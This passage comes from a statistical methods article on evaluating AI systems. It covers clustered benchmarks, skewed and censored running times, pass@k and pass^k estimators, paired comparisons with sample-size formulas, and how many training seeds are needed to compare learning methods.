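| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

DROP has the largest ratio partly because it has about 16 questions per passage, while RACE-H has between three and four. The correlation between questions in a cluster also matters. If all clusters in a benchmark were the same size, the design effect formula would imply a correlation of about 0.54 for DROP, 0.28 for MGSM and 0.09 for RACE-H. An evaluator therefore cannot guess the adjustment from the number of questions per cluster alone.

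Clustered standard errors are estimated from the spread between clusters, so they need a reasonable number of clusters. Qiu tested an equivalent method, a bootstrap that redraws whole clusters, on sets of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, where problems made from the same template form a cluster. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. On sets of 40 SWE-bench tasks from two repositories, they contained it only 53% of the time. With one repository they never did, because redrawing the same cluster always gives the same score.

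An evaluator with few clusters can estimate the within-cluster correlation ρ from other data and multiply the ordinary standard error by the square root of the design effect, √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of tasks per cluster. For ten templates with ten problems each, Qiu estimated ρ as 0.74 from separate problems, which gives a factor of about 2.8. This raised the standard error from 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the measured standard deviation of 9.2. Across the concentrated designs, the correction brought coverage to 93–98% on GSM-Symbolic and to 94% or 95% on SWE-bench, even with a single repository.

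Bowyer and colleagues propose a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate. In their simulations with small clustered benchmarks, only this model's intervals had the right coverage. Intervals based on the clustered standard error covered the true value too rarely. They generated the data from the same kind of model, which favors their method, but the method also did well when they changed the distribution of true scores.

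A grouping of tasks adds error, and should count as a cluster, only if another benchmark of the same kind would contain different groups. Passages in a reading test are clusters because another such test would use new ones, but algebra problems are not a cluster in a benchmark designed to have a fixed share of them. Qiu sorted MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, into 35 groups by subject and difficulty. When each simulated benchmark took all its problems from 12 randomly chosen groups, ordinary intervals contained the true score only 58% of the time. When every benchmark had the same mix of subjects and difficulties, they contained it 99% of the time.

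### Running times and other skewed outcomes

A pass/fail score is never more than one point away from its mean, but a running time has no upper limit. Suppose an algorithm takes one hour in 99% of runs and 100 hours in the rest. The mean is 1.99 hours, and about half of it comes from 1% of the runs. An experiment with 50 runs has a 61% chance of including no long runs, in which case the average is exactly one hour and the standard error is zero. With one long run, the average is 2.98 hours, so no set of 50 runs can give an average close to the true mean.

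Real costs are usually less extreme but still skewed. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests agents on physics research, reports a median cost of $15.24 for GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting, a mean of $26.91 and a 95th percentile of $90.77. These figures closely fit a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve. A lognormal distribution with this median and mean would have a 95th percentile of $88 and a standard deviation of about $39, and the most expensive 5% of attempts would account for about 28% of the total cost. The average of 50 independent attempts would then have a standard error of about $5.50, or about a fifth of the mean.

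Evaluators often stop long runs, which leaves some times unknown. Suppose a fuzzer runs ten times with a 24-hour limit. Eight runs find their first bug after 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 9 hours, and two find none. Statisticians call the times for those two runs censored, because they are known only to exceed 24 hours. The average depends heavily on how the evaluator treats censored times.

| Calculation | Result (hours) |
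|---|---|
| Mean without the two unfinished runs | 4.1 |
| Mean counting each as 24 hours | 8.1 |
| Total running time divided by bugs found | 10.1 |
| Mean counting each as 240 hours | 51.3 |
| Median | 4.5 |

Leaving out the unfinished runs is wrong, because it removes the slowest ones and makes the fuzzer look faster than it is. Counting each of them as 24 hours estimates the average time spent per run under this limit, but not the average time to find the bug. The third calculation estimates the average time to find the bug, provided the chance of finding it in the next hour never changes. Researchers who tune solvers often count an unfinished run as ten times the limit, which penalizes failure but makes the result depend mostly on the penalty.

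The median is 4.5 hours however long the two unfinished runs would have taken to find a bug, and it can be calculated as long as more than half of the runs finish. But ten runs give only a rough estimate. The interval from the second-shortest to the second-longest time contains the true median in 98% of experiments, because it misses only when at most one of the ten runs falls on one side of the median. Here that interval extends from two hours to an unknown time beyond 24 hours. If the runs had stopped at different times, for example because some machines crashed, the Kaplan-Meier method could still estimate the median. At each discovery, it calculates the share of the runs still going that continued without finding a bug.

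The median suits someone who wants to know how long a typical run takes. Someone who pays for all the runs needs the mean, because the total bill is the mean times the number of runs, but estimating the mean takes more data. The median can also hide failures, because a fuzzer that never finds the bug in 40% of runs may still have a short median time. Also reporting the share of runs that succeed within the limit helps. Here that share is eight out of ten, with a Wilson interval of 49% to 94%.

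A time cap can also be part of the definition of success. Chandra and colleagues stopped most tasks after eight hours and counted them as having no output. The score then measures success within eight hours, so there are no unknown times to estimate. Such a score can only be compared with scores under the same cap.

The bootstrap is useful for quantities without a simple standard error, such as a median or the ratio of two systems' average times. Miller considers it unnecessary for a plain average over many questions. Because the bootstrap redraws from the observed runs, it cannot produce an extreme value that the sample missed. In the example with 100-hour runs, if all 50 sampled runs took one hour, the bootstrap interval would have zero width. Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 tasks, and Bowyer and colleagues found them too narrow for the F1 score,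 a measure that combines a classifier's false alarms and misses.

### Why do pass@k and pass^k need more runs?

Some scores summarize several runs of the same task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, which is relevant when a user can try several times and recognize a correct result, as with a bug fix that automatic tests can check. Pass^k is the probability that all k runs succeed, which is relevant when the system has to work every time.

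With R runs per task and c_i successes on task i, Bjarnason and colleagues use these estimators, which require R to be at least k:

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(R − c_i, k)/C(R, k)

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c_i, k)/C(R, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The first fraction is the share of all groups of k runs that contain only failures, and the second is the share that contain only successes. If an agent passes three of ten runs on a task, there are 252 groups of five runs, and 21 of them contain only failures. The estimate of pass@5 is therefore 1 − 21/252, or 92%, and the estimate of pass^5 is zero.

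Putting the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ instead would give 83%. That shortcut underestimates pass@k on average, because errors in the observed rate do not cancel out when the rate is raised to a power. For the same reason, using pᵏ overestimates pass^k on average. The estimators that use C(a, b) are unbiased.

One run per task is not enough to estimate either measure for k above 1, because three agents with the same 50% average can have very different values.

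| Agent | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance on every task | 97% | 3% |
| Chances spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 83% | 17% |
| Always passes half the tasks, never the rest | 50% | 50% |

Real agents' pass@5 and pass^5 also differ widely from what their average success rate would suggest. If DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had the same 34.4% chance on every SWE-bench task, its pass@5 would be 88% and its pass^5 would be 0.5%. Bjarnason and colleagues measured 52.9% and 15.5% for this agent, and 76.2% and 49.1% for Devstral-2 in nano-agent.

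Running each task k times is enough to estimate pass@k or pass^k, but it gives only one yes-or-no result per task. The estimates are especially noisy for pass@k on hard tasks, where a small change in the success rate has a large effect. If an agent passes a task 10% of the time, the standard error from ten runs is 9.5 points for the success rate but 33 points for pass@5. Reducing the second error to 9.5 points takes more than 100 runs. Pass^5 has the same problem on tasks that the agent passes 90% of the time. On tasks that it passes half the time, both measures are easier to estimate than the success rate, because pass@5 is already close to 100% and pass^5 is close to 0%.

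Bowyer and colleagues suggest a Bayesian model for pass@k intervals and say it is unclear how best to construct a frequentist one. With many independent tasks, a frequentist interval can use a simple standard error. The benchmark's pass@k is an average of one estimate per task, so its standard error for the task population is the standard deviation of those estimates divided by √N, where N is the number of tasks.

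Intervals are harder to correct when tasks are clustered. When Qiu applied the design effect correction to pass@16 on GSM-Symbolic, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time with 20 templates and 76% with ten. The separate data used to estimate the correlation had 16 runs per problem, so each problem gave only one yes-or-no result for pass@16. The estimated correlation ranged from 0 to 0.61 depending on which problems were in those data. Increasing the number of original questions in the separate data from 15 to 24 raised coverage to 88% with 20 templates and 82% with ten.

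## How many tasks does it take to tell two systems apart?

A benchmark that happens to contain unusually hard tasks lowers the score of every system run on it. A paired comparison therefore runs both systems on the same tasks and analyzes the difference between their scores on each one. Taking the difference cancels much of the chance variation in task difficulty. If each system ran on its own tasks, the difference would include the variation from both sets.

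For single runs of systems A and B on a task, with scores s_A and s_B, the variance of the difference is

Var(s_A − s_B) = Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 Cov(s_A, s_B)

The covariance measures how strongly the two scores rise and fall together. Luck in A's run is independent of luck in B's, so the covariance comes entirely from the systems' expected scores. It is positive if tasks that are hard for one system tend to be hard for the other, and zero if the systems are tested on separate tasks.

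### Miller's sample-size formula

Miller puts the paired variance into the general planning relation:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)²(ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/δ²

- n is the number of independent tasks, and δ is the minimum detectable effect.
- z_α/2 and z_β are again 1.96 and 0.84 at the usual settings.
- K_A and K_B are the runs per task for each system, written R when both have the same number.
- σ_A² and σ_B² are the within-task variances of the two systems.
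- ω² is the variance, across tasks, of the difference between the systems' expected scores x_A and x_B. It equals Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2 Cov(x_A, x_B).

Miller's figure of 969 tasks for a three-point difference comes from an example with ω² = 1/9 and no run noise. Each model's score on a question is the probability it gives to the right answer, so σ_A² and σ_B² are zero without repeated runs. This scoring works when the answer is a single token. The ω² value is too large for Miller's assumptions, which are that both models' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. Each model's variance is then 1/12, so ω² is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, and 727 tasks are enough. An ω² of 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one third.

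His second example keeps ω² at 1/9, adds run noise of 1/6 for each model and fixes the number of tasks at 198. Going from one run per task to ten lowers the detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5 (exact arithmetic gives 13.3 and 7.6). Unlimited runs would lower it only to 6.6. Running ten times as many tasks once each would take the same number of runs as running the 198 tasks ten times, but would lower it to 4.2.

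### Pass/fail scores: counting disagreements

With one pass/fail run per task, the difference on a task is 1 if only A passes, −1 if only B passes, and 0 if they get the same result. Let q_A and q_B be the shares of tasks that only A and only B pass. The average difference is q_A − q_B and the average squared difference is q_A + q_B, so the variance is

q_A + q_B − (q_A − q_B)²

When two systems have similar scores, the last term is tiny, so the variance is almost exactly the share of tasks on which they disagree. If they disagree on 20% of tasks and one is three points better, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.20 − 0.0009)/0.03², or about 1,740 tasks. The better system would win about 200 of those tasks and lose about 148, and the remaining 1,390 or so wouldn't help show which is better. Detecting the same difference takes about 860 tasks with 10% disagreement and about 3,480 with 40%.

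McNemar's test (1947) uses only the tasks on which one system succeeds and the other fails. If the systems are equally good, each of these disagreements is a fair coin flip. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a 20-task example in which a new method fixes eight of the old method's failures and breaks one of its successes. In nine fair flips, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1, in either direction, is 20/512, or 0.039. The normal approximation gives 0.020, so the exact test is the better choice when there are few disagreements. With five or fewer, no result can be significant at the 5% level, because even five wins out of five give a p-value of 0.0625.

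Earlier, the repair agent's old version passed 50 of 100 tasks and the new version passed 56 of another 100. If both versions had run on the same 100 tasks, the result would depend on how often they disagreed:

| Tasks only the new version passes | Tasks only the old version passes | Standard error of the difference (points) | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 4 | 3.7 | 0.18 |
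| 18 | 12 | 5.4 | 0.36 |
| 28 | 22 | 7.0 | 0.48 |

The scores are 50% and 56% in every row. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that evaluators can't calculate the paired standard error from two average scores alone, so they have to save the result on each task. Anyone with only the averages must use the unpaired formula, which gives a standard error of 7.0 points in this example.

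In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), two ways of choosing video frames for a model gave different results on 35 of 200 questions, with 18 favoring one method and 17 the other. The detectable difference is 2.80 × √(0.175/200), or 8.3 points. The observed difference is 0.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −5 to +6 points.

### How much does pairing save?

If both systems' scores have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, pairing multiplies the number of tasks needed by 1 − ρ. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, checked this on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. The unpaired formula asked for a median of 2.15 times as many tasks as the paired one, and the factor ranged from 1.33 to 5.39. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, whose sample-size formula is in fact paired.)

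Kotawala also warns against a shortcut that gives about half the number of tasks needed because it leaves out one system's variance. The shortcut calculates a sample size from the variance of the other system's scores, p(1 − p), and multiplies it by 1 − ρ. For systems that score 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, it gives 515 tasks instead of 1,028.

Pairing helps less when the two sets of results are weakly correlated. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) compared models' accuracy on original and altered versions of the same images. Pairing cut the standard error of the change in accuracy by about 40% for digital corruptions. The reduction was less than 10% for the most extreme recaptured images, because results on those images hardly varied, whatever the difficulty of the originals.

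The savings from pairing can determine whether an evaluation finds any differences. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) tested all 1,653 pairs of 58 language models, correcting for the number of tests. An unpaired analysis told none of the pairs apart, while a paired analysis of the same scores told apart 54, which is still only 3% of them.

Even paired comparisons can reliably detect only large differences when the benchmark is very small. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) made 28 paired comparisons of methods for improving a model's answers, each on 150 questions. The standard errors ranged from 1.3 to 3.2 points with a median of 2.6, so the typical comparison could reliably detect only differences of 7.3 points or more. In a simulated example in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), power was only about 25% with 500 shared tasks, compared with nearly 80%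 with 2,000.

At the other extreme, Kotawala describes two models that differed by 0.46 points on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. The p-value was 0.049 by the normal approximation and 0.054 by the exact test. These figures imply that the models disagreed on only about 5% of the questions. Even so, detecting a true difference of 0.46 points with 80% power would take about 20,000 questions.

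Related tasks cause the same problem in paired comparisons as in single scores, since one system may do better than the other on a whole group of tasks. The evaluator can also correct for it in the same way, by applying the clustered standard error to the differences. When Kotawala treated the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro as clusters, the number of neighboring pairs among the benchmark's top ten models that fell short of 80% power rose from four to six out of nine. This adjustment is right only if another benchmark of the same kind would cover different subjects.

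### Two repair agents on 500 tasks

Suppose two agents both have the variances from the 500-task example, σ_b² = 0.113 and σ_w² = 0.1125. Let r be the correlation between their success rates across tasks. Then ω² = 2σ_b²(1 − r), which is 0.0226 if r is 0.9. With one run each, the detectable difference is

δ = 2.80 × √((0.0226 + 0.1125 + 0.1125)/500) = 0.062

or 6.2 points. With five runs each it is 3.3 points, and with ten it is 2.7.

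The correlation of 0.9 is an assumption, not a measurement. The table shows the detectable difference, in points, for other values.

| Correlation between success rates | 1 run each | 5 runs each | 10 runs each | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.4 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.3 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| 0.7 | 6.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 6.2 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 5.9 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 0 |

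The top row also applies to agents that run on separate sets of 500 tasks. The bottom row also applies to a claim about these 500 tasks only, because ω² drops out when the tasks are fixed. The correlation makes little difference with one run each, because run noise hides most of what pairing gains, but it makes a large difference with ten. Pairing works best combined with repetition, since it removes the shared task difficulty but leaves the run noise, which repetition reduces.

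Anthropic reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' question scores on popular benchmarks, which is indirect evidence about r, the correlation between the two agents' success rates. Luck in single runs weakens the correlation between scores, so an r of 0.9 becomes 0.9 × 0.113/0.2255, or 0.45, between the agents' single-run scores. That is near the middle of Anthropic's range, which makes 0.9 plausible but does not confirm it for repair agents. If the single-run correlation were 0.3, r would be only 0.6, and the detectable difference with ten runs would be 4.2 points.

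The two systems don't need equal numbers of runs. If the old version already has ten runs per task from an earlier evaluation on the same setup, a single run of the new version gives a detectable difference of 4.8 points instead of 6.2, at a correlation of 0.9.

### Wang's comparison of all pairs

Wang measured these quantities on real models using the all-pairs method, which runs a paired comparison on every two models with question-by-question results on a benchmark, then plots the standard errors against the models' accuracy. It leaves out pairs that differ by more than five standard errors, because the better model is already clear. The data include millions of results from public leaderboards and controlled experiments, with about 1,000 answers per question from each model on MATH500.

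If the models have several runs per task, the method also splits the paired variance into run noise, σ_A² + σ_B², and task noise, ω². The obvious estimate of ω² is the variance across tasks of the difference between the two systems' average scores. It is too high, because averages of a few runs still contain luck. The correction is to subtract the remaining run noise:

ω² ≈ Var(average of A − average of B) − σ_A²/K_A − σ_B²/K_B

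For two identical repair agents, ω² is zero, but the uncorrected estimate from five runs each would be about 0.045, twice the value assumed above. In Wang's test on MATH500, which also used five answers per question, the uncorrected estimate had a typical error of 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions.

Run noise usually exceeded task noise in the paired comparisons. On MATH500, the task part of the standard error was typically less than half the run part, even between different finished models. Wang's website also compares versions of models from training runs on two SWE-bench benchmarks, where the task part was even smaller relative to the run part.

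| Benchmark | Tasks | One system's score: total | Task part | Paired difference: total | Task part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.22 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the choice of tasks accounts for 67% of the variance of a single score but only about 1% of the variance of a paired difference between two versions, so the versions' success rates must have a correlation of about 0.99. The smallest detectable difference is 5.3 points with one run per task and about 1.8 points with ten.

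Wang compared two training runs that had started from the same version of a model. With one answer per question on SWE-bench Verified, the observed difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors. When Wang averaged each question's results over five successive versions from each run, the difference was 3.5 standard errors.

For HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, Wang gives approximate standard errors for typical pairs of models that score around 50%. The last column shows these standard errors multiplied by 2.80.

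| Analysis | Standard error of the difference (points) | Needed for significance | Detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 | 12 | 17 |
| Unpaired, many runs | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| Paired, one run | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| Paired, many runs | 1–2 | 2–4 | 3–6 |

### A shortcut for one run per task

Wang also found that the total standard error of a paired difference is predictable from accuracy alone. With one run per task,

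SE[A − B] ≈ SE[A] = √(p(1 − p)/N)

The standard error of the difference between two systems' paired scores is about the same as that of one system's score. If the scores were unpaired, it would be √2 times as large. The two standard errors are equal when both systems have the same variance and their single-run scores have a correlation of 0.5. The standard error of the difference is 18% larger than this approximation at a correlation of 0.3 and 23% smaller at 0.7, the ends of Anthropic's range.

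Wang explains the pattern with a simple model in which two systems of equal accuracy p have the same success rate on every task, so ω² is zero. The success rates follow a beta distribution that puts most tasks near 0% or 100%. The variance of one system's score then splits equally between tasks and runs, with p(1 − p)/2 from each. The paired difference contains the run noise of both systems, which adds up to p(1 − p), the same as the total variance of one score. The repair agent's two variances are almost equal, as in this model. For the two agents on 500 tasks, the approximation gives 2.1 points, and the full formula gives 2.2 at a correlation of 0.9.

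For planning, the shortcut halves the numbers in the first sample-size table. Near 50%, detecting a five-point difference takes about 785 shared tasks instead of 1,570 for each system, but a one-point difference still takes nearly 20,000.

The shortcut has exceptions. On multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, models that score near chance are mostly guessing, so there is little correlation between which questions they get right. If two models guess among four options on every question, pairing their results by question does not reduce the standard error, and the true standard error is √2 times the approximation. Two SWE-bench results from a system called SWE-Fixer were also outliers because they differed by a deterministic filter rather than a fresh set of answers.

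Temperature affects the split between run noise and task noise more than the total noise. On CRUXEval, which tests whether models understand what code does, run noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and task noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Some Llama models had more task noise than others because their output was more repeatable than expected, probably due to faulty settings. All of Wang's data come from benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong, and the analysis does not adjust for related tasks.

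Wang cautions that averaging many runs can mislead. If model A has a 60% chance of answering each true-or-false question correctly and model B has 61%, enough runs will make the difference statistically significant, although either model would get nearly everything right by taking a majority vote over many attempts. The average can also be higher for the less useful system. Suppose A has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while B always solves half of the problems and never the rest. B has the higher average, but a user who can check solutions and keep trying will eventually solve everything with A and only half with B.

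### Why do tasks dominate one score but not a difference?

Zhou and Wen found that task differences dominate the error of a single score, and Wang found that run noise usually dominates the error of a paired difference. Both can be true of the same systems. Pairing removes the part of the task variance that the systems share but none of the run noise. If both have the same variances, the paired variance with one run each is

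2σ_b²(1 − r) + 2σ_w²

Run noise is the larger part when r exceeds 1 − σ_w²/σ_b². For the repair agents, σ_w² and σ_b² are almost equal, so any positive correlation is enough. The median model in Zhou and Wen's experiment had a variance ceiling of 1.34, so σ_w²/σ_b² is 0.34 and r must exceed 0.66. For Qwen-Turbo, whose runs almost always agreed, r must exceed 0.95.

Repeated runs therefore help more when comparing two systems than when measuring one. Unlimited reruns reduce the variance by a factor of about 2 for a single repair agent, and by a factor of 0.2476/0.0226, or about 11, for the difference between two agents with a correlation of 0.9. The best number of runs per task is also higher. It is √(σ_w² c_p/(ω² c_g)) for two systems, by the same argument that gave R* for one. If tasks cost $50 each and runs cost $2 each, that is about 11 runs per task for each agent, compared with five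 when measuring only one.

If adding tasks takes no extra money or effort, one run per task is still the most efficient plan. Detecting a three-point difference between the two agents takes about 2,160 runs of each agent with one run per task, 2,950 with five and 3,930 with ten. More runs per task are better when tasks are scarce, because the number of tasks needed falls from 2,160 to 590 with five runs and 393 with ten.

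Run noise is sometimes the smaller source of uncertainty in a comparison. In *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), agents predict how a set of scientific experiments will rank, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rankings, from −1 to 1. Thirteen combinations of model, settings and scaffold ran on 100 public tasks. Run noise made up 20% of the variance of single-run scores, and 49% came from different systems doing better on different tasks. Pairing cannot remove that 49%, because the systems do not share it. Tasks therefore contribute 49/(49 + 20), or 71%, of the variance of a typical paired difference, and unlimited reruns would narrow the interval by only 16%.

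Pairing still helps there. In the benchmark's results, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.022 higher at medium reasoning effort than at maximum, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.031 to 0.074. That interval implies a standard error of 0.027. Without pairing, the standard error calculated from each setting's own interval would be 0.041. The smallest difference that 100 tasks can reliably detect between the two settings is about 0.075. If the true difference is 0.022, detecting it with one run per task would take nearly 1,200 tasks.

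## How many times should a learning method be retrained?

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek. They compared the scores of models trained with several recipes and built five new training datasets to improve those scores. Then they ran one recipe three times, changing only the seed, which set some of the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The three models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on the same 1,000 questions, a spread of 7.7 points that was larger than any difference they had found between recipes.

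With enough tasks and runs, an experimenter can measure the score of each of the three trained models very precisely. But a claim about the training method concerns all the models that the method could produce. The unit of replication is whatever an experimenter has to repeat independently to support a claim. For a claim about one trained model, that unit is a run of the model. A claim about the method needs several independently trained models, because all the runs of one model together count as a single observation of the method.

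### The between-training variance

Let σ_t² be the between-training variance, which is how much the expected scores of models differ when the same method produces them again and again. Suppose a method produces M models, and each runs R times on the same N tasks. As an estimate of the method's expected score on all tasks of this kind, the overall average has variance

σ_t²/M + σ_b²/N + σ_w²/(MNR)

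(A complete formula has a fourth term, divided by MN, because some trained models do unusually well on particular tasks.) σ_t² is not divided by N or R, so with one trained model, all of it would remain even with unlimited tasks and runs. For the fixed-benchmark target, σ_b² drops out as before, but σ_t² stays.

In *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (2026), more testing of each model would have improved precision only slightly. Three models, trained with different seeds to play the survival game Craftax, each played ten episodes in each of 1,024 game worlds. The standard error of each model's average reward was about 0.19, while the standard deviation between the three models was 0.57. Subtracting the testing variance from the variance between models leaves a standard deviation of at least 0.53, which no amount of testing would remove. Unlimited testing would therefore lower the standard error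 of the three-model average only from 0.33 to about 0.31, whereas training nine more models would halve the original 0.33.

Comparing two methods on the same tasks cancels differences in task difficulty but not the random variation from training, because each method's models are trained separately. With M models per method and a training variance of σ_t², the difference between the methods' average scores has a variance of at least 2σ_t²/M. Detecting a true difference δ with 80% power at the two-sided 5% significance level therefore takes at least 15.7σ_t²/δ² models per method.

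| Standard deviation between trainings (points) | 5-point gain | 3-point gain | 2-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 16 | 36 |
| 5 | 16 | 44 | 99 |

The bottom row matches the figures in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models. The guide reports a standard deviation of about five points between seeds. It also notes that many published gains are around two points and that almost nobody trains a hundred models to check a gain that small. The smallest numbers in the table assume a known standard deviation, as with repeated runs.

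### History: counting seeds in machine learning

Much of the early work on this problem dealt with deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) used the same algorithm to train ten agents to control HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. When they split the agents into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). But there are 126 ways to make such a split, and about six of them should be significant at the 5% level by chance. One significant split therefore shows that false alarms happen, but not how often. Henderson and colleagues suggested using power analysis to choose the number of training runs and did not recommend a fixed number.

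Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, measured how often statistical tests give false alarms. They trained one algorithm 42 times, repeatedly drew two groups of results at random and tested for a difference between them. With five trainings per group, a bootstrap test gave a false alarm about 10% of the time. The rate for Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances, was closer to the intended 5% but still above it.

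Colas and colleagues also calculated power for two versions of an algorithm on HalfCheetah. After five trainings each, the versions differed by 1,382 points of reward, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. If that were the true difference, a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in only one direction, would miss it 51% of the time with five trainings each and 19% of the time with ten. A two-sided test would miss it about two thirds of the time with five and 30% of the time with ten, and would need 13 for 80% power. They advise training more models than the calculation requires, because standard deviations from small samples tend to be too low.

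In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) compared sources of variation across five learning problems, including image classification and language tasks. For each source of randomness, they trained 200 models while holding the other sources fixed. The random division of the data into training and test examples produced the most variance. The starting weights, which researchers most often varied, generally produced less than half as much. Repeating the search for good hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) produced about as much variance as the starting weights.

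Trainings that share a choice also share its luck. If the scores of k models each have variance V and a correlation of ρ with one another, their average has variance

V/k + (k − 1)ρV/k

which is the design effect again, with trained models in place of runs. However large k becomes, the variance stays above ρV. When Bouthillier and colleagues varied only the starting weights, even 100 trainings were worth no more than about two that repeated the whole process, including the hyperparameter search. Varying everything except the hyperparameters made the 100 trainings worth between two and 100 complete repetitions, depending on the problem. It took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours for 100 complete repetitions.

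Bouthillier and colleagues propose a rule based on how often a model from method A beats one from method B. A counts as better if the confidence interval for that rate lies entirely above 50% and extends to at least 75%. If scores follow a bell curve, a 75% rate means that the methods' mean scores differ by about 0.95 standard deviations. For that rate, the usual sample-size formula for the underlying rank test gives 29 trainings of each method, with a 5% risk of a false alarm in a one-sided test and a 5% risk of missing the difference. Bouthillier and colleagues point out that none of this applies to models that someone only buys access to, because the buyer cannot retrain them and has no need to.

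Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, checked published conclusions by training five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games. Most earlier papers had used three or five trainings per game. The scores in those papers had put the algorithm OTR ahead of another, DER, but the larger experiment suggested that DER was better. The papers usually compared median scores across games, and Agarwal and colleagues found that doing so with reasonable certainty required 50 to 100 trainings per game.

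"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of all the scores and averages the rest. It is less noisy than the median and less sensitive to a few extreme games than the mean. The paper computes confidence intervals with a bootstrap that resamples training runs separately within each game. In its tests, the 95% intervals were about the right width with ten training runs per game and too narrow with three. Because this bootstrap never resamples the games, the intervals apply only to the games in the benchmark.

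Each agent in that experiment learned a single game, so a lucky training affected only one game's score. In such designs, the between-training term is σ_t²/(MN), so adding games does reduce it. Most language-model benchmarks differ because one trained model is tested on all the tasks.

### How much does retraining change scores today?

In recent measurements, scores varied much more between trainings for some methods than for others, so no fixed number of trainings can suit every method. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) compares three ways of adapting the same small Qwen model, with three trainings of each. On four benchmarks, the standard deviations across trainings ranged from 0.8 to 3.1 points. On a fifth, one method's models scored from 68.4% to 83.2%, a standard deviation of 7.4 points, while the other two methods stayed within 1.6 points.

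In *PRISM* (2026), a study of how to organize teams of language-model agents, three trainings were more than enough. The new method led ordinary fine-tuning by an average of 3.18 points across the benchmarks, and neither method's average varied by more than 0.20 points between trainings. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) found that, with some recipes for training a robot arm, models from the same recipe differed no more than chance would explain. Models from the SmolVLA recipe differed by more than that, mainly in whether the arm started moving at all.

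Estimating σ_t precisely also takes many trainings. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated a standard deviation of 4.4 points from their three models, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 27.7. If σ_t is 4.4 points, detecting their largest difference between recipes (6.3 points) with 90% power would take about 11 trainings per recipe. It would take three if σ_t is 2.3 points and about 400 if it is 27.7. Other properties of the same models hardly varied. All three reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning lengths were 132, 148 and 152 words, so a claim about language or length needs fewer trainings than one about accuracy.

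The standard deviation can also be a poor summary. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents 100 times on each of 59 control tasks with two common algorithms, PPO and SAC. In about two thirds of the cases, the scores clearly did not follow a bell curve. On a pendulum swing-up task, about 30% of PPO trainings failed. Three trainings would all succeed 34% of the time, and five would all succeed 17% of the time, so a small experiment could easily miss the problem. Even with many trainings, a narrow confidence interval for the average would not show the failure rate, which matters most to someone who plans to train only one agent. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the scores.

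Many current studies repeat only the last stage of training. PRISM's models all started from the same checkpoint (a saved version of a model). Three of the models in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) also shared a starting checkpoint, and the paper warns that the spread among them does not measure the variation of the full training process. This follows from the correlation formula, because if the shared starting model happens to suit one method, every repetition of the last stage gets that advantage.

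### Twenty-seven lineages on ARC-AGI-3

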